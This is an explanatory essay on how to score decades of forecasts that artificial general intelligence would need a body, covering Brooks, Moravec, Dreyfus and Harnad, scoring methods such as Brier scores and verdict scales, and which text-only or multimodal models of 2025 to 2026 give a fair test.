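# Scoring the forecasts that artificial general intelligence would need a body

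## Who said that intelligence needs a body, and what has been built since

Embodiment means having a body that senses the world and acts on it. From the 1960s onward, a number of philosophers, roboticists and cognitive scientists argued that artificial intelligence (AI) needed such a body. They said a computer that only took in and put out symbols would stay unintelligent, or would succeed only in narrow fields, however good its programming. Many of them also forecast what engineers would and would not manage to build. For decades nobody could check the broadest forecasts, because no machine came near general competence. Large language models, which learn mostly from text and have no body, now make it possible to check them.

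The forecasters fall roughly into three groups. Roboticists such as Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec wanted to build intelligence by starting with machines that move around. Philosophers and cognitive scientists, including Hubert Dreyfus, Francisco Varela, Arthur Glenberg and Rolf Pfeifer, held that human thought depends on the body. The psychologist Stevan Harnad, and later several linguists, asked how the words inside a machine could mean anything to it. The forecasters shared an opponent, though they disagreed about a good deal.

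### The programs they argued against

Until about the 1990s, much of AI research meant writing symbolic programs by hand. A programmer chose symbols for the things in a small domain and wrote down facts and rules about them, and the computer searched through combinations of rules until it reached a goal. In a classic exercise, the program gets a description of a room with a monkey, a box and some bananas hanging overhead, and has to find the steps that get the monkey to the fruit. The program never has to see or push a box. Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, objected that such a description already suits the puzzle, and that another task, such as deciding whether the bananas are rotten, might need a quite different one.

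The practice was based on the symbol system hypothesis, which holds that intelligence operates on a system of symbols. On this view, a reasoning program can work without regard to what the symbols stand for, and cameras and motors are attachments that supply symbols or act on them. Many psychologists thought of the human mind this way too.

Moravec (1991) recounts in *The Universal Robot* that by 1965 the programs had proved theorems in logic and geometry, solved calculus problems and played good checkers. But such programs failed outside their own domains. Moravec's example is a medical program that may prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, because it contains no model of people, diseases or bicycles. The Cyc project in Austin, Texas, set out to fix this by recording common sense in what its staff estimated would be over a hundred million logical sentences. Moravec thought that so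 many everyday details would overwhelm programs on the computers of the time, since each new fact can interact with all the others.

### Roboticists, and Moravec's paradox

In the early 1970s, research groups at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and mechanical arms to their computers. Moravec estimated that reasoning programs were by then about as good as college freshmen at their tasks. The best robot programs, however, took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed.

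Moravec's paradox is that tasks people find intellectually hard are often easier for machines than perception and movement, which people find easy. Moravec explained this by evolution. He argued that animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and that large parts of the brain are efficiently organised for them. Abstract reasoning, in his account, is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, so people are not very good at it and have had no competitor to reveal this. He roughly estimated that the average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow fields such as chess, and a million times less capable at perceiving and moving in the real world. These figures are order-of-magnitude guesses, based partly on comparing the human retina with computer vision programs and extrapolating to the whole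 brain.

Moravec's paradox concerns which abilities are harder to build. It does not follow that a machine needs a body to reason. If reasoning is easier to build, one could even infer that engineers might achieve it without the harder abilities. Moravec's own claims left room for this. He called mobile robots "the most likely route" to common-sense reasoning and learning from experience (Moravec (1984), in *Robots That Rove*), and elsewhere described work on their control and perception as "one of the best ways" to general AI (Moravec (1990), in *The Stanford Cart and the CMU Rover*). He expected the conventional AI industry to keep perfecting reasoning in the meantime, and thought engineers would join the two lines of work in the 2030s.

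Brooks, who led the mobile robot group at MIT's AI laboratory, made a stronger claim. His physical grounding hypothesis states that an intelligent system must have its representations grounded in the physical world, which requires sensors and actuators (motors, arms, wheels). Typed input and output did not count. He used the name nouvelle AI for the project of building intelligence up from simple robots on this principle. Its engineering practice, behaviour-based robotics, builds a robot from layers that each connect sensing directly to action, with no central model of the world. One of the group's robots moved around offices and collected empty soda cans from desks.

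### Philosophers and cognitive scientists

Dreyfus had started much earlier, from philosophy. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the RAND Corporation, listed forms of human information processing that programs left out, such as tolerance of ambiguity. He concluded that significant progress in two of his four areas of intelligent activity would have to wait for an entirely different sort of computer, whose only existing prototype was the human brain. He made the body central to his argument in a September 1967 article, "Why Computers Must Have Bodies in Order to Be Intelligent". AI researchers reacted badly, and Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, ridiculed the argument that a computer-controlled arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong.

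*What Computers Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1972) gives the full argument. It begins with Dreyfus's account of recognition, in which people grasp the whole before the parts. A listener hears the same sound as different phonemes depending on the meaning he expects. Someone who reaches for a glass of water and gets milk tastes neither at first, and can tell whether the milk is fresh or sour only after recognising it as milk. Dreyfus held that this sort of anticipation belongs to the body and its practised ability to move and handle objects. He argued that a digital computer has no equivalent, because it has to take up each piece of information explicitly or not at all. If the "higher", detached forms of intelligence derive from these bodily ones, then work on reasoning alone has started in the wrong place.

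Before Moravec described it, Dreyfus noticed the irony that computers did best at logic, supposedly the highest human faculty, and badly at the pattern recognition that people share with animals. But he wrote that a programmed digital computer would still fall short, "even one on wheels which can operate manipulators". He allowed that engineers might in principle build an artificial embodied agent from parts sufficiently like those of a human being. He therefore objected to programmed digital computers as much as to the lack of a body, which makes his forecasts hard to score.

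By the 1990s a wider research programme called embodied cognition had formed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition*, its members share little beyond the conviction that computer-inspired cognitive science failed to appreciate the body's role. Some of them drew on phenomenology, the philosophical study of lived experience, as Dreyfus had. Varela, a biologist, wrote *The Embodied Mind* (1991) with Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the book as the classic source of enactivism. Enactivists hold that cognition emerges from an organism's sensing and moving, and *The Embodied Mind* presents cognition as continuous with the processes that keep even a bacterium alive. Glenberg, a psychologist, argued that people understand a sentence through the actions their own bodies could perform. Pfeifer, a roboticist in Zurich,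 built machines to show how much apparent intelligence can come from a body's shape and materials.

Most of this is theory about humans and other animals. Even if it is right, a forecast about machines needs the further premise that there is no other way to reach the same abilities. Some of these writers argued for that premise, and others seem to have assumed it. Critics have also replied that the body affects thinking but is not part of it.

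### Harnad's dictionary

The third group began with a narrower question. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad asked how a symbol's meaning could be intrinsic to the system that uses it, when the meanings in a computer program seem to exist only in the heads of the people who read its output. Symbol grounding is the connection that a system itself makes, without a human interpreter, between a symbol and the thing it stands for.

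Harnad illustrated the problem with a person trying to learn Chinese as a second language from only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each string of characters is defined by other strings, so looking them up never leads to what any of them means. This is hard but perhaps not hopeless, since people who decipher ancient scripts do something like it, helped by a first language and experience of the world. Harnad thought that learning Chinese as a first language from the same dictionary would be impossible, and that a purely symbolic model of the mind faces a similar task.

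Harnad's remedy started with the senses. A system would form copies of what its sensors deliver, learn to pick out the features that separate horses from mules and donkeys, and attach a name to whatever has them. Once it had linked enough names to its senses this way, it could learn others from descriptions alone, such as "An X is a Y that is Z". He proposed using neural networks, which are webs of simple units whose connection strengths change with experience, to pick out the features. The linguist Emily Bender and others revived his worry around 2020, this time about neural networks that receive only text.

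### How a language model is made

Engineers begin with an enormous collection of text from web pages, books and computer code. They cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give each token a number. They then set up a neural network with billions of adjustable values that start out random. The network receives a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that might come next. If the text reads "the cup fell off the table and", the tokens for "broke" and "landed" should get high probabilities and "sang" a very low one.

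The error for each prediction is −log p (using the natural logarithm), where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.25 gives an error of about 1.39, 0.5 gives about 0.69, and 1 gives zero. An automatic procedure calculates how each adjustable value in the network contributed to the error and shifts each one slightly to lower it. The developers repeat this over as many as trillions of tokens. Nobody writes rules of grammar or facts about cups into the network, so any that it comes to contain are there because they lowered the error.

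The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it further on examples of instructions with good responses, and often on human judgements of which of two responses is better. In a later stage, which became prominent in 2024, they give the model problems whose answers a computer can check, such as a mathematical result or a program that must pass tests. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens the patterns that led to correct ones. The finished model generates one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next.

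A text-only model is trained only on text and receives only text as input. It gets no images, sounds, or readings of force, temperature or balance, and it never moves an object and registers what happened. It therefore has no sensorimotor experience, which is what a system learns from its own sensing and physical action. It does get an immense number of descriptions by people who had such experience. Its predicament resembles that of Harnad's dictionary reader, although its training text is vastly larger than a dictionary and shows words in use as well as in definitions.

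### From 1965 to 2026

- 1965: Dreyfus publishes his RAND report.
- About 1970: SRI, a research institute in California, builds Shakey, a wheeled robot that plans with logic. Its vision program needs about an hour to find a block and a ramp in a simple scene, as Moravec reports.
- 1980: Stanford retires its Cart, a camera-guided vehicle that took some five hours to cross a large room.
- 1990: Brooks sets out the physical grounding hypothesis, and Harnad the symbol grounding problem.
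- 1991: *The Embodied Mind* appears.
- 2003: Robot vacuum cleaners are on sale, with what Moravec (2003) calls "insectlike minds".
- 2017: Researchers at Google publish the transformer, the network design behind most later language models.
- 2020: OpenAI presents GPT-3, a text-only model.
- 2022: OpenAI opens ChatGPT to the public.
- 2023: Google DeepMind presents RT-2, a vision-language-action model, which is a robot controller built on a pretrained vision and language model and trained further to output movements.
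- 2024: OpenAI releases o1, a model trained to work through problems at length before it answers.
- 2025: *Embodied AI in Machine Learning* (2025) argues that robots of this newer kind are "only weakly embodied" and inherit some of the problems of the old symbolic programs.
- Late 2026: The leading language models are multimodal, which means that their training includes images, sound or video as well as text. They write and run software, and most of them work without any robot attached.

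### What evidence can now decide

The symbolic programs of the 1970s and 1980s were written by hand and had no bodies, and critics blamed both features for their failures. As long as every disembodied system was also hand-written, nobody could tell how much each feature mattered. Language models also have no body, but they learn from data. Few of the early forecasters considered such a system. Brooks stated in a footnote that his work had nothing to do with neural networks, and Moravec listed them among the well-publicised fads of the 1980s.

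Brooks himself asked for this kind of test. In 1990 he quoted a remark that the symbol system hypothesis was an empirical claim to be judged "true or false on the basis of evidence", and added that the same was true of his own hypothesis. Where a forecaster named something that a machine without a body could not do, we can now check whether such a machine does it. Harnad's question was about understanding. He discussed a computer whose written Chinese nobody could tell from a native speaker's, even over a lifetime of testing, and still denied that it would understand a word.

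## How to turn a statement about bodies into a claim that can be scored

Most of the people who argued that intelligence needs a body gave neither a date nor a test. Brooks's central sentence on the subject is typical. To build an intelligent system, Brooks wrote in 1990, "it is necessary to have its representations grounded in the physical world". A reader in 2026 could think that the success of language models plainly refutes this, or that it has no bearing on it at all, depending on what he takes "intelligent" and "grounded" to mean. A scorer should therefore settle the meanings before looking at the results. The procedure has six steps:

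1. Find the original wording, with the sentences around it.
2. Name the class of system, the ability, the strength of the claim ("cannot", "may", "not by this route") and any date.
3. Classify it as a necessity, sufficiency or order claim.
4. Decide whether it concerns what a system can do or whether the system understands.
5. Fix the evidence that would count for and against it.
6. Give a verdict.

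### Earlier assessments of AI predictions

Much of this procedure follows the method that *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) applied to five well-known cases. The paper counts every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction, with or without a date. Someone who believes such a statement should expect different events from someone who doesn't. The paper sorts predictions into four types: dates and outcomes, scenarios (if this happens, that will follow), plans (this method will reach that goal), and general claims about an approach, including claims that it is impossible. Most embodiment forecasts belong to the last type, though Brooks's nouvelle AI was also a plan.

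*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses a database of 257 statements made between 1950 and 2012, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter assembled by searching the literature systematically. Ninety-five of the statements gave a timeline for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each timeline to a single median date and found that experts disagreed with one another about as much as non-experts did. Leaving out dates beyond 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. More than a third of all the predictions placed AI between 15 and 25 years after the time of writing, and the predictions that had already failed showed the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala attribute these results to the task, since experts judge best when they quickly learn whether they were right, and people who forecast AI almost never do. Writers who said AGI would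 need a body rarely gave dates, so the results apply to them only indirectly, but they are still a reason not to give a roboticist's forecast extra credit before checking it.

The 2014 study's test of predictions by the inventor Ray Kurzweil is its closest model for scoring a mixed set of claims. In 1999 Kurzweil published a book with many predictions for 2009. Armstrong and colleagues broke these into 172 statements and gave them to nine volunteers in random order. The volunteers judged as many as they could on a five-way scale, accepting anything that had come true by 2011. They made 531 judgements: 146 true, 82 weakly true, 73 weakly false, 172 false and 58 impossible to classify. Armstrong and colleagues counted the first two groups as correct, which gives 42 per cent. In earlier assessments that Kurzweil commissioned, 102 out of 108 predictions and 127 out of 147 were judged correct.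 The three counts divide the predictions differently, but that hardly seems enough to explain the gap. Armstrong and colleagues thought 42 per cent was impressive for predictions that were often quite specific, though they admitted that it is hard to judge in hindsight how obvious a prediction once was.

### From the original wording to a definite claim

Brooks did not accept typed input as grounding, and he added that the system must get all its knowledge from physical sensors, which rules out grounding by text. A scorer who copied only his famous sentence would miss this, and could argue that a language model's representations are grounded at second hand because the people who wrote its training text had bodies.

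The class of system is then any system that has no sensors and actuators in the physical world. The word "body" can still be ambiguous, though. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, repeats a distinction he has made since 1991 between being situated and being embodied. A situated robot responds to the here and now of the world, not to an abstract description of it. An embodied robot acts physically and gets immediate feedback on its own sensations. He writes that a robot with a face, cameras and a voice that converses well with people is situated but not really embodied, since it has no physical interaction with its surroundings. A robot thrown into the air that moves its limbs to stop itself spinning is embodied but not situated. The distinction came a year after the sentence, so a scorer shouldn't use it to interpret the hypothesis. It does show that a roboticist may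 require much more of a body than a camera attached to a computer.

The ability is harder to specify because Brooks did not define "intelligent". He allowed that many animals are intelligent to some degree, but he also named "general purpose human level intelligence" as the goal of the whole field. A scorer can test for the abilities he listed as late products of evolution: problem solving, language, expert knowledge and its application, and reason.

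A forecast that a body is "necessary", or that machines "cannot" do something without one, is about as strong as a claim can be, because a single machine that does it without a body refutes it. A forecaster who writes only that machines "may" need a body risks very little. A claim can also be limited to one method, as when Dreyfus objected to programmed digital computers, and then only success by that method refutes it. Moravec's 1984 description of mobile robots as the most likely route to common-sense reasoning is weaker still, because it could have been a sensible estimate at the time even if another route succeeded first.

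Brooks gave no date, so his claim in full is that no system without physical sensors and actuators will ever reach human-level general intelligence, as shown in its language, problem solving, expert knowledge and reasoning.

### Necessity, sufficiency and order

This is a necessity claim, a forecast that a capability cannot be reached without a body. The same 1990 paper also contains the other two kinds of claim. Brooks wrote that his side believed it had in principle found the foundation of intelligence, and that starting from simple robots could lead to "vastly more ambitious systems". This is a sufficiency claim if we read it as a forecast that building up from simple robots will produce intelligence. He also argued from evolutionary history that language and reason are "rather simple" once an animal can move about and sense its surroundings well enough to survive. That is an order claim,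 a forecast about which abilities must come first or will prove harder.

The three claims need separate verdicts because one can be true while another is false. Movement may be harder to build than reasoning, even if a machine can reason without moving. Or a body could be necessary for intelligence while Brooks's way of building one fails.

Necessity, sufficiency and order claims also need different evidence. One counterexample refutes a necessity claim, but no number of failed attempts to produce one proves it, since the next attempt might succeed. A single success by the forecaster's method establishes a sufficiency claim, while failure counts against it only once people have seriously tried the method. For an order claim, the scorer has to define what counts as reaching each ability and then compare the dates. Brooks's order claim is that language must come after physical competence and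 becomes simple afterwards. Language models bear directly on the first part, but to test the second, someone would have to start with a physically competent robot.

### What a machine does and what it understands

A capability claim is about what a system will or won't be able to do, and the system's performance can settle it. Performance alone does not settle an understanding claim, which is about whether the system means or understands what it says.

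The best-known claim about understanding in AI is the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room argument, from 1980. Searle imagined himself in a closed room, following written instructions that let him answer questions in Chinese as well as a native speaker would. He argued that since he wouldn't understand any Chinese, a computer running the same instructions wouldn't either. Armstrong and colleagues point out that this argument doesn't limit what a computer can do. Searle would say the same about a machine with all the behaviour of a human, so a better chatbot is not evidence against him.

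Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless tried to derive a forecast from the intuition behind Searle's argument. In their example, two teams race to build a machine that can pass for a person in conversation, one with ordinary programming and the other with brain-like components. If only the second kind of machine can really understand, and if it is harder to imitate understanding without having it, then the second team should be more likely to win. Armstrong and colleagues added the second premise themselves. Almost any philosophical argument can yield a prediction with a premise like that, but whoever adds the premise shares responsibility for the result. A failed prediction of this kind would not weaken Searle's own argument.

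Several writers on embodiment moved between claims about capability and claims about understanding, sometimes within a page, so a scorer has to separate the two. If someone holds that a machine without a body cannot understand the word "heavy" and will therefore make elementary mistakes about heavy things, only the prediction about mistakes can be scored. Brooks's sentence is fairly easy to classify as a capability claim, although "grounded", which describes what he thought a system needs, might sound like a matter of meaning. He judged intelligence itself by what robots and animals do, and he wanted evidence to decide between his hypothesis and its rival.

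### Fixing the evidence and giving a verdict

The next step is to decide what would count, before looking at how any machine performs. Brooks's own complaints about unfair tests are useful here. He used "puzzlitis" for the habit of testing a system on the most obscure case anyone can think of, and wanted tests that arise naturally in the setting where the system works. He also thought it unfair to deny that elephants have an intelligence worth studying because they don't play chess, and remarked that nobody complains when a medical program can't climb a mountain. Both points apply to language models as much as to robots. A model's failure on a contrived riddle is weak evidence against its general competence, and its inability to carry a box is no evidence that it can't reason. A high mark on one examination is likewise weak evidence in its favour, so the scorer should look for good performance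 on all four abilities on Brooks's list, on problems the model has not seen in training.

The table defines the five verdicts and gives the result that would lead to each of them in Brooks's case.

| Verdict | When it applies | Result that would lead to it for Brooks's sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | Something happened that the forecaster ruled out, or something he promised did not happen by its date or after a full trial | A system without sensors and actuators matches people in language, problem solving, expert knowledge and reasoning |
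| Partly held | The claim has separable parts, and events agreed with some and contradicted others | Such a system matches people in some of these abilities and, after serious attempts, clearly falls short in others |
| Held | Events agreed with the claim by its date or, if it has no date, serious attempts to prove it wrong have so far fallen short | Engineers work on such systems for decades and none comes near human competence |
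| Still open | The date has not come, or nobody has yet run a fair test | Nobody has built a strong system of this kind, as was the case in 1990 |
| Not scorable | No observable result would count against the claim | "Intelligent" turns out to mean "able to act in the world", so that a body is necessary by definition |

A verdict of "held" on an undated necessity claim is always provisional, so the scorer should date it. The verdict on Brooks's sentence then depends on two factual questions: whether any current model is disembodied in his sense, and how well it performs.

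Scoring a claim is also different from judging the person who made it. Armstrong and colleagues compare the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer conference, which launched AI as a field, with Dreyfus's attack of 1965. The Dartmouth organisers were the leading experts of their day and had a carefully divided plan, but their expectations turned out to be very wrong. Dreyfus got a great deal right, despite being an outsider with no technical standing. At the time, it would have been reasonable to believe the organisers over him.

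### Literal and charitable readings

A literal reading gives the words the meaning they had when the author wrote them. A charitable reading is the most defensible version of the claim that the same text supports. It must rest on something the author wrote at the time and still rule out some possible result.

Brooks's paper supports a charitable reading, in which he was forecasting that a robot would do badly if its knowledge had not been built up from its own sensing and acting. When he considered the objection that researchers could skip the early stages of evolution and start directly with symbols, he replied that robots based on symbols performed worse than physically grounded ones. Without careful grounding, he argued, a robot's symbols will not fit its sensors and actuators. His argument concerns machines that have to act in the physical world, so the evidence for testing this forecast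 comes from robots whose controllers started out as language models. The literal claim could fail while the charitable one holds, or both could fail.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend finding the most reasonable falsifiable version of an argument and scoring that. They warn against the debater's trick of exaggerating an opponent's claim and narrowing one's own. But the falsifiable version can be much weaker than the original, as one of their own examples shows. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that AI is impossible, because a human can see that a certain self-referring sentence about a machine's logic is true and the machine cannot. From this they extract the prediction that self-reference will be a problem for advanced AI, which is testable but could come true even if intelligent machines were common. A scorer who reported only that version would credit Lucas with a forecast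 he hardly made and leave his actual conclusion unexamined.

Scoring only the literal version, by contrast, penalises people for loose phrasing in a lecture or polemic and can miss the point they cared about. When the two readings lead to different verdicts, the scorer should therefore report both readings, each with the words that support it.

### Brooks's labels for dated predictions

Brooks later took unusual care to make his own predictions scorable. On 1 January 2018 he published a long list of predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, using three labels. "NET" and a year means no earlier than that year, "BY" and a year means that the event will have happened by then, and "NIML" means not in my lifetime, for which he set a cutoff of 1 January 2050, just after his 95th birthday. Some predictions have both a NET and a BY date, which gives a window. In an early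 *Predictions Scorecard* he explained that a NET 2019 prediction is accurate if the event did not happen before 2019.

A forecaster who uses NET can only be wrong by being too pessimistic. If the event happens decades after the date, or never, the prediction still counts as accurate, so a high score on such predictions shows caution more than foresight. Brooks concedes that his NET dates for human settlement of Mars will probably be scored as correct, even though he now thinks they were far too optimistic. His 1990 sentence is a stronger claim than any of the three labels allows, since even NIML applies only until 2050.

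Brooks (2025) added a category called "hemming and hawing" for cases where something that looks like an event he thought was far off has happened, but the underlying achievement differs from what people had expected. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) gives driverless taxis as an example. Waymo, a taxi service owned by Google, runs cars with nobody in the driver's seat, but customer agents, remote staff who can send commands, and gig workers who come to shut doors all help keep the cars running. Brooks claims accuracy in such cases, arguing that in 2018 "self-driving" meant that no human gave the car any further control inputs.

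The rule addresses a real problem that also arises with language models, which may use means a forecaster never considered to do what he ruled out. It is also easy to abuse, especially when the forecaster is the judge. Brooks's 2018 entry for the first driverless taxi service specified fixed pick-up points and restrictions on weather and time of day, but did not mention remote helpers. Under a fair version of the rule, a forecaster could appeal to a missing feature only if he had named it beforehand or if nearly everyone at the time took it for granted. Brooks could then defend his 1990 sentence by objecting that a successful system secretly had sensors and actuators, but not that it had learned from a great deal of text, because he set no limit on the amount.

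Brooks has also relaxed a criterion in a way that made his own prediction more likely to fail. He had predicted that driverless taxis would reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities no earlier than 2028, and in 2026 he announced that he would count services with remote helpers after all. He still expects to be right and has marked the prediction as accurate about eighteen months early. On the five-verdict scale, it stays open until the date arrives.

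He reports that he has never altered the text of his predictions, but the original post gives NET 2022 for the first driverless taxi service and the 2026 table gives NET 2021. Whatever the explanation, a scorer who relied on the later copy would have the wrong year.

### Putting numbers on confidence

The five verdicts treat a hesitant forecaster and a certain one alike. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, takes their confidence into account. It is

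(p − o)²

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to an event and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose the event is that a disembodied system reaches general competence, and that it happens. A forecaster who had given it a probability of 0.05 scores (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025. At 0.30 the score is 0.49, and at 0.50 it is 0.25. If the event had not happened, the same three forecasters would have scored 0.0025, 0.09 and 0.25. Near-certainty therefore gains a little when it is right and loses a lot when it is wrong.

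The score also gives people a reason to be honest. If someone believes the probability is q and states p, his expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term doesn't depend on p, and the first is smallest when p equals q, so he can't improve his expected score by exaggerating.

These authors gave no probabilities, so any number attached to their words is the scorer's assumption, and the scorer must vary it to see how the results change. Brooks's "necessary" might correspond to a probability of 0.01 that a disembodied system would reach general intelligence, or to 0.20 if he was overstating his case to make a point. If such a system does reach it, the 0.01 forecast scores 0.9801 and the 0.20 forecast scores 0.64.

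The choice of probability can even reverse a comparison. Suppose a forecaster said that ten events could not happen, and one of them does. The average score is 0.0925 if the scorer reads each "cannot" as 0.05 and 0.13 if the scorer reads it as 0.30. Lower scores are better, so the confident reading does better. If two of the ten happen, the averages are 0.1825 and 0.17, and the confident reading does worse. If the ranking of two authors depends on this choice, their words don't support a ranking.

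### How scoring goes wrong

Brooks's paper contains several bold lines, but quoting only the boldest would leave out his hedges. He wrote that both his side and the defenders of symbolic AI had only "vague hopes" that their successes would generalise, and that the two approaches seemed somewhat complementary. He also called his own view a dogma. These hedges don't change the word "necessary", so the literal claim stands. But they affect how high a probability anyone should attribute to him, and they weaken the sufficiency claim considerably.

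People also widen or narrow a criterion after the event. Brooks once wrote online that astronauts had reached the Moon without AI or machine learning. Someone replied that the spacecraft's tracking used Kalman filtering, a method for estimating a position from noisy measurements, and claimed that this was machine learning. Brooks answered that the term has always meant learning from examples and saving the result for later use, which a Kalman filter does not do. His critic had widened the term to make the Moon landing a counterexample. Forecasters also narrow terms that have become inconvenient. Armstrong and colleagues note that Dreyfus later said he had never claimed that AI's achievements were impossible, but they discount this because his 1965 report strongly suggests that progress was close to a limit. They also recommend imagining that somebody else, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury,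 wrote the prediction, to check whether one's opinion of the author is affecting one's judgment of it.

The worst distortion may come from choosing only forecasts that failed, which is easy to do by accident because failures are more entertaining to quote. Wang and Potter's systematic search was one protection against this, and taking every 2009 prediction in Kurzweil's book was another. In the embodiment debate, a scorer should take all the testable claims from a chosen text, including the dull ones, and do the same for people who thought that bodies didn't matter. A scorer who chose only failures would include the wrong suggestion in Dreyfus's 1965 report that digital computers were near their limit, but would miss its correct warnings that the optimism of the time would fade, that a good chess program was still a long way off, and that ambiguity in language would cause serious difficulty.

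## Which systems are a fair test of a forecast about disembodied machines

Brooks's hypothesis is about machines without physical sensors and actuators, so only a machine of that kind can refute it. The best-known systems of 2026 don't obviously qualify, because they accept photographs and speech, run programs and search the web, and some robots now use a language model in their controllers. A scorer has to check how a system was trained as well as how people use it, because a model tested only on text may have learned from millions of pictures.

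### Four kinds of system

Text-only models meet the condition, although one could object that a computer is a physical object and so has a body of sorts. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, reply that a computation doesn't depend on the machine that carries it out, since engineers can swap the hardware and get the same result. Brooks probably wouldn't have raised the objection, because the programs he criticised also ran on computers. His wording covers text-only models, since he rejected typed input as grounding. Harnad's dictionary argument covers them too, although its stated target was the symbolic program. Dreyfus's argument is harder to apply, because he objected to digital computers that take up every piece of information explicitly, and his defenders can argue that a network with billions of learned values doesn't do this.

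Multimodal models also learn from images, sound or video. Such a model didn't point the cameras that took its pictures and couldn't walk round an object to see its other side. Brooks demanded actuators as well as sensors, and by his later distinction even a talking robot with cameras is not really embodied, so a multimodal model's success would still count against him. Harnad asked only that a network learn names from sensory input. A model trained on captioned photographs does something quite like this, and its success may even support his proposal. Since the model has had the output of sensors, it is not strictly disembodied, and an undisputed result would require a model that has never received a picture.

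Some models can call a search engine or run a program and read the output, and developers train many of them by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. These models act and get feedback, as the embodiment writers partly wanted, but they act only on software. Brooks's forecast still applies to them as worded, because he required the physical world. Someone who cares more about the loop of acting and sensing than about physical objects could disagree, and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni proposed software agents in the 1990s for roughly that reason. The distinction is less clear when a tool has effects outside the computer. A model that directs a laboratory robot has actuators, and so in a way does one that can ask a person to look at something. A scorer should leave out any result that depended on such help.

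A model that controls a robot has sensors and actuators, so nothing it achieves can refute the claim that a body is necessary. It can test the charitable reading of Brooks, which is about how well robots perform. *Embodied AI in Machine Learning* calls these robots only weakly embodied. It also critically examines cross-embodiment learning, in which engineers train a controller on data from many different robots. The controller therefore learns partly from bodies other than its own. The scorer should decide beforehand whether learning this way counts as embodiment. Otherwise a theorist could count the robots as embodied only when they succeed.

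Many leading models of 2025 and 2026 are multimodal and so are not clean tests. Researchers at Meta and the University of Oxford, in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), give GPT-4o, Gemini and Qwen3.5-Omni as examples of a general move away from language alone. It is often impossible to tell from outside how much the pictures contributed. Keh, Mercat and colleagues (2025), in *Should VLMs be Pre-trained with Image Data?*, point out that several models known to have learned from images from the start, Gemini among them, have undocumented training procedures. (A VLM is a vision-language model.)

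### Strong text-only models

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) documents two strong text-only models. OpenAI released their weights, the values learned in training, so that anyone can run them. In the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2025) identify two more from the Chinese company Alibaba and compare them with their own model, which also takes images and sound.

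| Model | Date | Training inputs | Exceptions and cautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | Trillions of tokens of text, with an emphasis on science, code and general knowledge; then problems in coding, mathematics, science and other subjects (OpenAI) | OpenAI trained it to use a web browser, a Python programming environment and other software functions |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | The same | The same |
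| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Instruct and Thinking versions | July 2025, going by their names | Text (Xu and colleagues) | The label "text-only" comes from a report on a different model |

The tools are a minor exception, because OpenAI also trained its models to work without them, and a tester can switch them off. Training text written by a multimodal model would be harder to detect. Developers often train one model on another's answers, as Xu and colleagues did at a later stage of their work. If the model that wrote the answers had learned from pictures, it could pass on some of what it learned in words. Before relying on other candidates, such as the reasoning and mathematics models of the Chinese company DeepSeek, a scorer needs to check their inputs and exceptions in the same way.

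All the models in the table are more than a year old, and in OpenAI's own tests the larger of its two performed close to o4-mini, which was not OpenAI's best model even then. The models that offer a clean test are therefore weaker than the leading systems. If a text-only model succeeds at a task, that counts fully against a claim that the task requires a body, but a failure may only mean that the model is small or old.

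### Whether pictures help with text

If training on images made models much better at text-only tasks, a multimodal model's success at those tasks would be poor evidence about disembodied machines. Several groups have tested for this effect by training models with and without images under otherwise similar conditions.

Keh and colleagues trained about 300 models, the main ones with 1.4 billion adjustable values. In one set of runs, the models started from random values and trained on 28 billion tokens, with a varying share from captioned images. The larger that share, the worse the models did on text tasks. Another set started from a text model that was 80 per cent of the way through its training. In these runs, a small share of images slightly improved the text scores, while larger shares lowered them. But the total stayed at 28 billion tokens, so every image token displaced a text token,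 and the lower scores may reflect only the reduced training on text. Keh and colleagues also finished by training all the models on questions about images, so even those trained without images until then were not strictly text-only when tested.

Xu and colleagues compared two models of the same size trained on the same text, one of which also learned from images, video and sound. On 13 text benchmarks, this multimodal model scored higher on seven, lower on five and the same on one. Its average advantage was about 0.7 points, half of which came from a single programming test, EvalPlus, where it scored 73.96 and the text-only model scored 69.70. On another programming test, MultiPL-E, it scored 64.79 and the text-only model 65.75. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, it scored 81.69 and the text-only model 81.24. Xu and colleagues concluded that they could not measure any gain in language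 ability from images or sound.

That comparison has some weaknesses. The team tested its own product, at only one size, and added images and sound together. It also reports that the models went through each kind of data equally often and used exactly the same amount of computation, but it is hard to see how both could be true when one model had much more data to process. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) gives scores for a later generation, in which the multimodal model is slightly behind on most text tests (for example, 83.9 against 85.9 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions). This was not a matched experiment, so the gap could have other causes.

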